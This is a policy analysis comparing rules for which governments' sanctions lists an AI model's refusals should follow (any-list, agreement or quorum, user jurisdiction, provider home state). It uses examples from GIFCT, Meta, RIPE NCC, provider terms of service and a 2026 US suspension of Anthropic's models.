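The April episode also shows that mistakes on the UN list can be hard to correct. If a committee needs consensus to change an entry, one member can keep an outdated or wrong entry in place. A wrongly listed person may have to satisfy all 15 members, and in Iran's case the members disagree about whether the committee even exists. Under a rule that compares national lists, the person has to persuade only one of the governments.

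### Precedents from internet companies

Technology companies have already used the UN list as a common reference. GIFCT runs a database of hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of images, videos and other files. When a member company finds terrorist material, it can add the hash to the database, and other members can check whether the same file appears on their platforms.

When GIFCT wrote the database's rules in 2017, only images and videos from people or entities on the UN's consolidated list qualified. The companies had different definitions of terrorism, and GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* explains that the UN list gave them a baseline they could all accept.

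The baseline was narrow. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged in a review of the database that nearly all the hashes came from groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Islamic State. In 2019, after a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, live-streamed his attack, the forum began to accept material that attackers film themselves. Three manifestos that circulated widely among white supremacists still didn't qualify in 2021, although GIFCT described them in the same review as terrorist and violent extremist propaganda.

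The rule in GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) is much wider. A hash qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It is associated with a terrorist entity on the UN list.
- A perpetrator or accomplice made the content, and the attack was serious enough to activate GIFCT's incident response.
- The content fits a behavioural category, such as an attacker's manifesto or a branded terrorist publication.

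Critics had called for such a change. A GNET article (2021) objected that the UN list largely ignored violent extremism, which the forum also exists to counter. A follow-up GNET article pointed out that a group can meet the Security Council's criteria for terrorism without ever being sanctioned, and urged the forum to write its own definition.

GIFCT's experience suggests that a provider that starts with the UN list will come under pressure to add to it. GIFCT responded by adding rules about content and conduct rather than recognizing more governments' lists, and an AI provider could do the same. If its model already refuses to help anyone buy missile parts illegally, the sanctions rule doesn't have to cover every arms dealer. The comparison is limited, though, because GIFCT lets each member decide what to do about a match, whereas a refusal rule determines the response.

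Tech Against Terrorism, which helps companies deal with terrorist material, chose a broader starting point. In November 2020 it launched the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which finds and verifies such material and alerts the companies hosting it. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *Module 5*, the organisation keeps a baseline list of groups under a Group Inclusion Policy rather than defining terrorism itself. Its stated starting point was a small set of "designated violent Islamist and far-right terrorist groups".

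The platform added the Proud Boys and the Three Percenters, two North American far-right groups, in July 2021, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. Canada had designated both groups earlier that year and the UN had designated neither, so one government's decision was apparently enough. The platform's practice looks closer to the any-list rule, applied to a chosen set of governments, than to an agreement rule.

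The order in which the platform added groups is open to criticism. It began including official Taliban content only in August 2021, after the Taliban had seized Kabul, although the movement had been under UN sanctions for years. Tech Against Terrorism said that events had sped up an expansion it had already planned. Its comparison of 12 designation systems, *Who designates terrorism*, makes the broader complaint that governments leave companies to decide who is a terrorist.

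The same comparison shows a problem with quorums. Canada's list is based on a legal definition of terrorism, while Germany lists groups as anti-constitutional. If both countries list a group, they have agreed to act against it but haven't necessarily made the same finding about it.

Ukraine asked the organisations that administer internet names and addresses to act against Russia, and they declined. In March 2022, a group that included two members of the European Parliament and a former head of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, published *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*, a proposal that relied on the judgement of network operators. One of its principles, according to Digital Watch's *Internet experts*, is that cutting a whole population off the internet is disproportionate.

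The proposal was for a list of addresses and domain names that network operators could choose to block automatically. Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, wrote that the list would be empty "99% of the time". An entry would be added when "the Internet community" believed that a military or propaganda agency was bad enough to deserve sanctions. This required no fixed number of votes, and any operator could ignore the decision.

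One network engineer called it a "colossal mistake" to weaponise the internet, and another asked whom the community would censor next. Woodcock agreed with the first that disconnecting countries harms people. Woodcock told the second that many such blocking lists already existed for spam and malware, and that only military and propaganda networks would qualify. This is a real limit, but it leaves open who decides what counts as propaganda. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, published an essay against such calls, and *To sanction or not to sanction the Internet access* (2022) used it as the opposing text in a debate that April.

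The Internet Sanctions Project, which followed, was more conventional. It set out to give operators machine-readable data on people and entities that a government has legally sanctioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Government designation is easier to defend than the opinion of an undefined community, but operators still have to decide which governments' lists to use.

### What the rule lets through

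The most obvious objection to the agreement rule is that most national designations would have no effect, because even close allies disagree about particular targets. CSIS found that fewer than 1 per cent of American designations over Cuba appear on an EU or UK list. Allies matched 74 per cent of the individuals in the American programme on Russia but only 31 per cent of the entities. The low figure for entities is a problem for a model whose users mostly want contracts with companies.

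A defender of the rule can answer that the Cuban gap is a reason to adopt it. European governments know about the American measures and have chosen not to copy them, so a model that refused a buyer in Madrid because of them would be overriding her government's policy. The gap on Russian companies is harder to defend. The US lists far more companies than its partners do, partly because governments differ in how many cases they can process. A company may therefore be missing from the European list because nobody in Brussels has reviewed it.

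Agreement also takes time. For sanctions related to Iran, the median delay between an American listing and the matching EU or UK one ranges from roughly 200 to over 400 days. If a model can make payments, a company on the American list could use it to move money for most of a year. The delay does much less harm if the model only drafts letters.

Differences in ownership rules create another gap. Suppose Viktor Karsholm were on the American, EU and British lists and owned exactly half of a warehouse company that no list named. Only the British ownership threshold would leave the company unsanctioned, but a strict agreement rule would then let the model pay it. Karsholm could arrange all his holdings to suit the most lenient test. A provider can close this gap by requiring the lists to agree only on the owner and then applying one ownership test of its choice.

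### A provider's own legal duties

Following the agreement rule literally could make a provider break the law. If Karsholm Freight is on the SDN List but no other, an American provider's model would pay the company's invoice under the rule, even though American law forbids the provider to do so.

The natural repair is to refuse whatever the provider's own law requires and use the agreement rule for everything else. If the home list is one of the lists being compared, this combined rule refuses exactly the same parties as the home-state rule, because every party on all the lists is already on the home list.

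A quorum avoids this result. With $k = 2$, an American provider would refuse everyone on the SDN List and anyone else whom both the EU and the UK had listed. The agreement rule could still apply to requests that the provider's law doesn't clearly cover, such as drafting a contract that someone else will sign. The provider would refuse those requests only if all the governments had listed the party.

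### Lists that copy one another

Governments often do not decide independently whom to sanction, although the case for agreement assumes that they do. After the UN restored its 121 Iranian names, the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) announced that 121 designations had been reapplied. Two days after the sanctions returned, the EU had already begun adding Iranian names to its own list through the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1982* (2025). For a party on no other list, one UN decision could thus raise $c(p)$ from 0 to 3 within days and satisfy a quorum of three.

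The problem gets worse if a provider counts more countries. The screening company Castellum.AI estimates in its *Global Sanctions Index* that 78 per cent of countries have no list of their own and apply those of bodies such as the UN and the EU. A single UN decision could therefore satisfy a rule that requires 50 countries to agree.

A provider can correct for this copying by counting decisions instead of lists. It could treat a UN listing as sufficient alone, since 15 states had to accept it, and leave out national entries that only carry out a UN decision. The quorum would then apply to governments that listed the party on their own authority. The Iranian names would still count under this version, so the difficulties of the snapback dispute would remain.

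Copying among allies is harder to detect. In 2022 several G7 countries sanctioned hundreds of Russian oligarchs and other elites within days of one another, and CSIS recommends that Washington prepare its designations for "rapid partner uptake". If London and Brussels rely on a file from Washington and the file is wrong, all three lists will contain the same error. Still, the Cuban figures show that allies sometimes decline to follow, so their agreement is some evidence for a listing. How strong it is depends on whose information each government used, which a provider often cannot find out.

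## Following the law where the user is

Under the user-jurisdiction rule, a model applies the sanctions lists in force where the user is. A buyer in Jakarta can get help with any contract that Indonesian sanctions law allows, even if the US or UK has sanctioned the other party. A buyer in Lyon can't get help with a contract that EU sanctions forbid.

### The case for local law

An importer in Lyon breaks the law where she lives if she pays a company listed by the EU, but not if she pays one listed only by the United States. A model that refuses to help with the first payment and helps with the second makes no mistakes, judged by what is lawful for the user, provided that it has her correct location and no other country's law also applies to her. She can also influence that law by voting, petitioning or suing. The buyer in Jakarta has no comparable influence over the British government, whose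 listings would make the model refuse him under the any-list rule.

The rule also spares the provider some political decisions. The provider doesn't have to choose which lists are major, decide how many governments must agree, or settle the dispute over the 121 restored Iranian names. Its model would refuse to deal with those parties for users in London, where British law covers them, but presumably not for users in Shanghai.

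Local courts can also correct mistakes in sanctions lists. If a court strikes out a listing, the model's refusals based on it end at once in that country, whatever other governments have decided. The Court of Justice's March 2026 ruling on half-owned companies shows how a court can protect people from an overly broad list. This advantage depends on the quality of the courts.

### What the model has to know

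Which sanctions apply depends on the user's location, and can also depend on their nationality, residence and employer's place of incorporation. A provider can estimate location from an IP address and residence from a billing address. It rarely learns a user's nationality unless it checks identity documents, and it may know the employer only if the user has a company account.

Suppose an American citizen works in Dubai, at a branch of a French engineering firm.

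- Her location puts her under the law of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).
- Her nationality puts her under the US list, because American sanctions apply to citizens wherever they live.
- Her employer's incorporation in France brings in the EU list, which binds the firm in Dubai as it does in Lyon.

Her residence adds no further list while she stays in Dubai. If she worked from London for a week, the British list would also apply to her, even though her home and billing address had not changed.

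The Emirati duty differs from the American one. The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (74) of 2020 Regulating the Terrorist Lists* requires "any person" to freeze, within 24 hours, the funds of parties on the UN list or the country's own Local Terrorist List. It also forbids providing them with "financial services or other related services". Breaches can bring one to seven years in prison, according to Global Sanctions' *United Arab Emirates*.

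Under *Sanctions Screening*, from the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE), banks must check customers' names at least daily against both the UN Security Council's list and the Emirati cabinet's terrorist list, and screen every payment before completing it. They may add other countries' lists if they see a risk, but Emirati law doesn't require them to check the thousands of names that Washington has listed for other reasons.

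Each fact about the engineer, taken alone, gives a different set of answers:

| Company she wants a contract with | Location only | Nationality only | Employer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karsholm Freight, on the US list only | Draft it | Refuse | Draft it |
| A company on the EU list only | Draft it | Draft it | Refuse |
| A company on the Emirati list only | Refuse | Draft it | Draft it |

She or her firm would break a law by dealing with any of the three, so each column is wrong about two of them. The right answer for her may also be wrong for a colleague. A French colleague could probably take on the Karsholm contract if no American took part in the deal. And if the Dubai office were a separate Emirati company instead of a branch, the EU list would not bind it directly.

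A complete version of the rule would use the set $J$ of all places whose sanctions bind the user. The model would refuse if $p$ is in $F(j)$ for at least one $j$ in $J$. For the student in Nairobi, if she is Kenyan and has no foreign employer, $J$ contains only Kenya. For the engineer, $J$ contains the UAE, the United States and France, so the result is close to that of the any-list rule.

Asking every user for a passport would be intrusive and could lead to overcompliance like that Douhan found at banks. It would be more practical to select lists by location for private users and let business customers choose their own. The Emirati central bank and the Wolfsberg Group both leave a similar choice to banks with offices in several countries.

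### Search results, images and local versions of ChatGPT

Google was in a long legal dispute over whether to apply one region's law to users everywhere. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice recognised that people in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their own name. Google removed such links only from the versions of its site for EU member states. In May 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered it to remove them from every version.

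Google refused, but later offered to hide the links from anyone whose IP address appeared to be in the country where the person concerned lived, whichever version of the site they used. The CNIL found this insufficient and fined Google €100,000. Google challenged the fine before France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

The answer came in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019). The judges reasoned as follows:

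1. Removing the links worldwide would protect people's data most fully, and EU legislators would have the power to require it.
2. Many other countries don't recognise the right or approach it differently, and the balance between privacy and access to information varies around the world.
3. The legislators had not tried to strike that balance for users outside the EU, so Google had no duty under EU law to remove the links there.
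4. Google did have to remove them for searches throughout the EU, using measures that prevent or at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching them.

An AI provider could conclude from this that it need not refuse something in Jakarta because the law requires it to refuse it in Lyon, and that a location-based control may be good enough without being perfect.

Both lessons have limits. The Court interpreted data protection law that didn't clearly extend the right beyond the EU, whereas EU sanctions law expressly binds EU nationals and companies abroad, so the judgment would not excuse a model that helped the French firm's Dubai branch pay an EU-listed company. The Court also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved, so even Google could not be sure that a local remedy would always be enough.

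AI companies have started to use national boundaries as well. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that some governments had banned Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, or issued warnings about it over sexualised images of women and children. According to the statement in DW, the German broadcaster, X responded in January 2026 by stopping the Grok account from editing photos to put real people in revealing clothing, for all users. It blocked the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

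In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI makes a broader commitment to respect local laws as part of making AI locally relevant. It promises that if a legal requirement makes ChatGPT omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user in that response what kind of information is missing and why. Localisation may change an answer's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of its facts.

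*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how ChatGPT might follow local law in the UAE. The public there would keep the global version, with changes only where Emirati law prohibits content. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 were also preparing a separate version for the government. One person who worked on that version said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

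These policies cover what a model may show or say. None of them mentions sanctions lists, so one can only guess whether OpenAI would apply local law to a request for help with a listed company. OpenAI's promise of an explanation could also be hard to keep in some settings. MENA Rights Group's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) points out that Resolution 74 requires banks and certain other businesses to stop their staff from warning customers that a freeze is coming. A bank in Dubai might therefore have to switch off the explanations in its customer-service chatbot.

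### Different answers across a border

Under this rule, the buyers in Houston and Lyon get opposite answers about Karsholm Freight. Someone could start the contract in Lyon, fly to Houston and find that the model won't finish it. If both buyers edit one shared document, it isn't clear whose location should count.

A defender can reply that the laws differ and that a uniform answer wouldn't change them. Helping both buyers would mean helping the one in Houston break American law, and if the model refused both, the one in Lyon would lose a lawful deal. This argument seems convincing for contracts and payments, but less so for plain facts, since what a company does is the same in Houston and Lyon.

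Users can also misstate their location, which makes this rule less reliable than one that treats everyone alike.

### Governments that list their critics

On 8 January 2025, the UAE put 11 people and eight companies on its terrorist list for alleged links to the Muslim Brotherhood. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that at least nine of the people were political dissidents or relatives of dissidents, and that only two of the 11 had ever faced a terrorism accusation or conviction. None of the 19 names was on the UN, EU or UK list.

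All eight companies are British. Wasla for All ran workshops for children learning Arabic. Future Graduates helps people apply to British universities, and the dissident who once owned it sold his shares in 2021. The annex to the UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (1) of 2025* (2025) also names a company called "Imagine Ltd", so a model that matched names without checking registration numbers would probably also refuse to deal with unrelated firms with similar names.

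Suppose a family in Dubai is about to move to England and asks a model to book and pay for lessons with Wasla for All. Under the user-jurisdiction rule, the model refuses because the UAE has listed the company as a terrorist organisation.

Emirati law allows a life sentence for mere contact with a listed person. Four exiles whom the UAE had listed told Human Rights Watch (2021) that the authorities had threatened their families with prosecution for "communicating with terrorists". A model that fully followed this law would refuse to help a woman in Sharjah write to her listed brother. A provider could avoid that result by applying the asset freeze but not the ban on contact, though the woman would still need a warning that she could be prosecuted.

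The argument from local courts is at its weakest here. Under Resolution 74, a listing and a challenge to it proceed in these steps:

1. The Supreme Council for National Security proposes a name, without telling the person, if it finds reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Cabinet then issues the listing.
2. The listed person can submit a written grievance, which goes to the same Council for study.
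3. The Cabinet makes the decision on the grievance.
4. If the Cabinet rejects it or 60 days pass without an answer, the person has another 60 days to apply to the court for state security offences. That court's ruling is final.

MENA Rights Group objects that the grievance process stays within the executive and ends with the body that made the listing. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, nobody listed in January had filed a grievance, at least partly because they didn't trust the institutions, so the lack of court challenges from them isn't evidence that the listings are sound.

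However, a provider can't simply dismiss the UAE's whole list. Of the 38 people and 15 entities the UAE listed in 2021, 14 people and two entities were also on other international lists. In May 2026 the UAE added 16 people and five entities over alleged links to Hezbollah, according to Gulf News' *UAE designates 16 individuals, five entities on its Local Terrorist List*.

The best defence of the rule is that it limits the damage to one country. A parent in Leeds could still use the model to book lessons with Wasla for All, but would lose that help under the any-list rule if the provider counted the Emirati list as major. Following the user's local law gives the company some protection but does not help the family in Dubai.

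A provider could go further and make an exception for listings that amount to persecution. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to enable persecution anywhere, although it doesn't say whether enforcing a terrorist list could count. But someone at the company would then have to decide which listings are genuine, and avoiding such judgements was one of the main reasons for following local law.

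A mechanical test would need less judgement. The model could honour a local listing only if the UN or at least one other government had listed the same party. Of the 53 names from 2021, 16 would pass, but none of the 19 from January 2025 would, at least on the lists that Human Rights Watch searched. A provider that applied the test evenly would also have to disregard an EU listing that no other government or the UN shared, even when a user in Lyon asked to pay the listed company. If Emirati law binds the provider, for example because it has an office in Dubai, the provider would have to apply the freeze even to parties whose listings failed the test.

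### When the provider's own law forbids the service

An American provider can't pay Karsholm Freight's invoice for the purchasing manager in Lyon, even though French law would let her pay it herself. The provider has to add its own country's list to the user's, so the model refuses if $p$ is in $F(u)$ or in $F(h)$. For an American provider that uses location alone, the combined rule works out as follows:

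| User's location | Lists the model applies |
|---|---|
| Houston | US |
| Lyon | US and EU |
| Dubai | US, UN and Emirati |

The rule no longer holds users only to the law where they live. The French user is subject to the American list as well as her own government's, while the American user is subject only to the American one. The provider also imposes a foreign policy after all, although Congress and the Treasury chose it. The provider's contract terms may restrict users further, and a blocking law in the user's country might forbid the provider to refuse requests because of American sanctions.

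Local law can still govern matters that the provider's home law does not settle. These may include drafting a contract that the manager in Lyon will sign herself. The model could then follow French law for the draft and American law for the payment, so the manager would get her contract and pay the invoice through her own bank.

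## Following the law of the provider's home state

Under the home-state rule, a model refuses requests involving parties listed by its provider's government, wherever the user is. An American provider's model would refuse to draft the Karsholm Freight contract even for the buyer in Jakarta.

### The list a provider can't leave out

The case for the home-state rule starts from the fact that an American company could not lawfully make payments under either the agreement rule or the user-jurisdiction rule without adding its home list to that rule.

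A provider complies with its home law only if it refuses every party in $F(h)$, and the home-state rule refuses exactly those parties. Where home law clearly covers a request, no compliant rule can refuse fewer parties. A provider that wants to restrict its users as little as its own government allows will therefore adopt this rule.

The rule is also easy to apply. Like the any-list rule, it doesn't require the user's location, and it needs only one ownership test. An American provider would use OFAC's test, so its model would never have to work out who controls a board. An exception for general licences would also be manageable, since only one authority issues them.

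OFAC publishes the SDN List, so a user who gets a refusal can look up the name. The listed party can petition for removal or sue, and the provider risks a penalty if it ignores the list. None of this would be true of a list that the provider wrote itself. Following the government's list also means that an employee in San Francisco doesn't have to decide whether the restored UN sanctions on Iran are valid, or whether a British company that teaches children Arabic is a terrorist organisation. The provider can tell the user that the law requires it to apply the list.

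A provider's home state isn't always obvious, though. ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have a contract with OpenAI Ireland, while users in Britain have one with a Delaware company. Taken literally, the rule would apply the EU list to a subscriber in Lyon and the American list to one in Leeds. But OpenAI Ireland probably has to apply both lists to the subscriber in Lyon, because foreigners may not cause an American company to break US sanctions.

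### Sanctions clauses in providers' terms

Terms of service set out what users may do and don't instruct a model to refuse anything, but they are the closest thing to a published choice of sanctions lists. OpenAI uses the same clause in its *Terms of Use* (2026) and its *Europe Terms of Use*. Mistral AI, the French developer of Le Chat, has two versions, *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) and *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) updated its terms in March.

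| Terms | Embargoed places | Listed people and companies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, both versions | Those under US embargo | Those restricted under "applicable trade laws" |
| Mistral AI, outside the EU | Those under comprehensive EU, US or Singapore sanctions | Any "applicable" list, including those of OFAC, the US Commerce Department, the EU and the UN |
| Mistral AI, EEA | US embargoes, for users of the iPhone app | US government lists, for users of the iPhone app |
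| DeepSeek | Those under comprehensive sanctions, with no country named | Any "applicable" list, with none named |

OpenAI follows the home-state rule for places, but its wording for people and companies does not specify whether the relevant trade laws are those that bind OpenAI, those that bind the user, or both.

The gap matters because the clause, besides limiting who may hold an account, bars users from using the service "for the benefit of" a restricted party. Suppose the purchasing manager in Lyon has ChatGPT draft her contract with Karsholm Freight. If American law counts as applicable, she has probably broken OpenAI's terms, although French law allows the deal.

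Under the governing-law provisions, French law governs the contract of a student in Lyon who uses ChatGPT privately, while California law governs the manager's contract because she uses ChatGPT for business. A court would use the governing law to interpret each contract, but it would still have to decide whose sanctions the word "applicable" covers.

Mistral, a French company, goes beyond EU law by making users outside the EU declare that they aren't on American lists either. It also excludes residents of Cuba, which is under an American embargo but no comprehensive EU one. The mention of Singapore makes more sense given Mistral's dispute rules, which put users in the Asia-Pacific region under Singapore law and users in the Americas under California law. Mistral seems to have chosen its lists by market, much as the Wolfsberg Group suggests for global banks. Its account policy is closer to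 the any-list rule than to the home-state rule.

In the EEA, Mistral's general terms refer only to applicable laws, "including sanctions and export control laws". Someone in Paris who opens Le Chat in a browser therefore makes no promise about American lists, but if she installs the iPhone app, she has to declare that she is on no US government list of restricted parties. The same clause gives Apple the right to enforce the terms, so the requirement probably comes from Apple. A European provider that distributes its product through an American company can end up applying American lists to Europeans.

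DeepSeek makes its users "solely responsible" for complying with the sanctions laws that cover their use of the service, which suggests that each user's local law determines which list applies. But mainland Chinese law governs the contract, and a Chinese court might well apply China's own list. In that case, the machine shop in Ohio could not use DeepSeek to prepare its bid to Northrop Grumman.

Other American providers' terms are no more precise. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit uses that violate any applicable law, including laws on exporting data or software "to and from the United States or other countries". Google's general terms require users to obey applicable sanctions and export control laws but don't specify which country's.

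Vague wording such as "applicable" suits a provider's lawyers because it leaves users to work out which laws bind them and doesn't need rewriting when a government adds a name to its sanctions list. But an engineer could not turn it into a refusal rule, because "applicable" could mean the home-state rule, the user-jurisdiction rule or a combination of the two.

### Anthropic's ownership restriction

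Anthropic has also barred customers whom no government has listed. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced that the company would no longer serve organisations controlled through their ownership from places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The bar applies wherever the organisation operates and includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

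This resembles the ownership rules in sanctions law, except that the owner doesn't have to be a listed party. For example, Anthropic won't sell to a games studio in Singapore that is 60 per cent owned by a Shanghai company, even if neither company is on any sanctions list. Both companies have $c(p) = 0$, so none of the refusal rules would lead a model to turn the studio away.

Anthropic's main reason is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers prefer. It argues that a subsidiary abroad could pass on what it builds with Claude to a hostile military, or help its parent develop a competing model through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). According to the technology news site The Decoder, the Financial Times pointed to a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore that Chinese firms use to get around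 controls and acquire American technology.

The security argument has some force, since a rule based only on the customer's address would be easy to evade. But by that argument, every company with a Chinese majority owner is a risk, whatever the company does. EU sanctions law lets a half-owned company rebut the presumption that its owner controls it, but Anthropic's announcement describes no such procedure.

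Anthropic also said it didn't want these companies to use Claude to compete globally with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, a reason that has little to do with intelligence services. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left for Google DeepMind soon afterwards, wrote that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's statements against China and that they were part of his reason for leaving.

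A private company may generally choose its customers, and Anthropic presented the bar as a way to advance democratic interests. But a provider that does this can't claim that it is merely following the law and leaving judgements about governments to others. Anthropic itself called China an "adversarial" nation. The bar also applies to accounts, so it doesn't require Claude to refuse a user in Jakarta who wants to write to the Singapore studio.

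### How Meta and RIPE NCC apply their home law abroad

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has applied American designations to users worldwide for years. Under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, Meta removes them from its platforms and restricts what other people may post about them. The strictest tier includes groups and people that the United States has designated as foreign terrorist organisations, global terrorists or drug kingpins. Meta also adds names of its own.

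In October 2021 The Intercept, an American news site, published a leaked copy of Meta's list with more than 4,000 entries. Nearly 1,000 entries in the terrorism category were marked as coming from the American list of global terrorists. Researchers who spoke to The Intercept objected that the harshest rules fell mainly on Muslim, Middle Eastern and South Asian groups, while largely white American militias faced lighter ones. Part of this imbalance probably comes from the source, because a government's list of foreign terrorist organisations can't include domestic ones. A company that follows such a list will treat foreign groups more strictly unless it adds domestic groups itself.

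The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, objected that the restrictions were too broad. In 2022 it overturned the removal of an Indian newspaper's post reporting a Taliban announcement that schools for women and girls would reopen. In 2024 it criticised Meta for removing nearly every use of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to people on the list. The Board found that the word has several meanings and that the policy suppressed a great deal of legitimate speech.

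Meta deleted a news report about girls' schools, though American sanctions law did not obviously require it to. It took names from a list meant mainly to stop dealings with those named, and used them to restrict what people could write. An AI provider would repeat the mistake if its model refused to discuss the Taliban because the United States had sanctioned them.

The Board also asked Meta in 2021 to publish the list, or at least examples from it. Meta declined to publish the full list, saying this could endanger its staff and help banned groups evade its rules. A user whose post was removed therefore couldn't check whether a government or Meta had chosen to list the name. A provider that mixed its own entries with the SDN List would lose much of the openness that makes the home-state rule attractive.

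RIPE NCC has applied its home law more narrowly. It is a non-profit association in Amsterdam that registers internet addresses for networks in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. In 2022 it declined Ukraine's request to act against Russian networks, but it has to follow EU sanctions when it deals with its members, including those outside the EU. The Dutch foreign ministry told it that internet addresses count as economic resources.

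When the EU sanctions a RIPE NCC member, RIPE NCC freezes the member's registration. The member can't obtain more IP addresses or transfer the ones it has, but it keeps them, and its network stays online. An AI provider could similarly have its model decline to pay a sanctioned company's invoice but still help the user understand what the contract says.

### Laws that foreign users can't vote on

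If an American provider follows its home state's law, its model applies every OFAC decision, even for a buyer in Jakarta who has no vote in the United States. The US government may also list people whom the buyer's own government supports, or officials of an international body, as it has listed officials of the International Criminal Court.

Part of the reply is that buyers in international trade are normally affected by foreign laws they can't vote on. A German machine tool, for example, is subject to German export rules even when the buyer is abroad. The foreign user of an American model chose an American service, and under this rule he is restricted by one foreign government's sanctions instead of those of every government on a merged list. He can also switch to a French or Chinese model if he dislikes the result.

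This reply is weaker when the alternatives are poor. If the French model is much worse at drafting contracts, the buyer has to accept poorer work to be free of American sanctions. He also may not know which government's list applies to him, because a local software company can sell him an American model under its own brand. A provider could reduce this problem by naming the list whenever its model refuses.

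When a model helps with a deal that only the user's own law forbids, the user alone is responsible for knowing that law. That may be reasonable for a purchasing department with lawyers, but an individual could easily take the model's help as a sign that the deal is allowed.

Since providers follow their home governments, models from different countries refuse different people. Karsholm's customers could move from the American model to the French one, so the American refusal would stop little of his business. A defender can answer that an American provider isn't responsible for what a French one does, and that this variety keeps any single government from cutting a company off from every model.

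### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A home government can restrict more than dealings with listed parties. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

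The order was an export control, not a sanctions listing. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access the models. The government had reportedly learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and reach their hacking abilities. Anthropic complied, though it said that the examples it had seen were minor and that other public models could find the same flaws.

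Mayer Brown questions the order's legal basis. The department had long advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department regulate such access. One provision the letter relied on concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to civilians in other countries, such as a schoolteacher in Denmark.

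This weakens the claim that home-state law is public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out soon after the suspension that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Letters of this kind normally stay private. Anyone can still read the SDN List, so the claim holds for sanctions designations. But a provider that promises to follow its home state's law may sometimes have to turn users away and be unable to explain why. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little notice.

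The law allowed challenges to the order, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to have it set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Two weeks after the first letter, the department exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. A foreign user without an American company to sue on their behalf would have had a harder time challenging the order.

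European officials saw the suspension as a warning about depending on American providers. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that a European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged in a July action plan that access to the most advanced AI often depends on "non-transparent processes". In October, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the brief shutoff was increasing Europe's desire for its own technology.

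Researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin told journalists that Europe must build and run its own capable models because American ones can disappear at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete and preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Ballesteros argues in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* that full independence is neither possible nor desirable, and that Europe needs enough leverage to make the dependence mutual.

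Many European companies seem willing to accept the risk. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most still put performance and productivity ahead of full sovereignty. Their choice is some evidence that an American model is worth having even under American conditions, though it shows little about whether those conditions are fair.

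The order bound Anthropic regardless of its model's sanctions policy, so no refusal rule would have kept Fable 5 available in Europe. The home-state rule therefore doesn't create the dependence, but it can increase it. American law may not apply to a contract that the manager in Lyon will sign herself. If the model still refuses to draft it because the other party is on the SDN List, the provider has given the US government influence over her business that the government may never have claimed.

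## How many parties each rule refuses, and how often wrongly

If providers follow their home state's law, an American one refuses about three times as many parties as a French one. Sanctions Checklist's *Data Sources*, a page from an unofficial website that combines public lists, shows 19,629 entries on the SDN List on 30 November 2026, 6,458 on the UK list, 6,303 on the EU's list of financial sanctions and 1,007 on the UN's.

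These list sizes alone limit how many parties each combined rule can refuse. The agreement rule refuses only parties on all four lists, so it refuses at most 1,007, the length of the shortest list. The any-list rule refuses at least 19,629 parties, the total if every name on the other lists is also on the American one, and at most 33,397, the total if no name is on more than one list. It therefore refuses at least 19 times as many parties as the agreement rule.

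### Counting every list in the world

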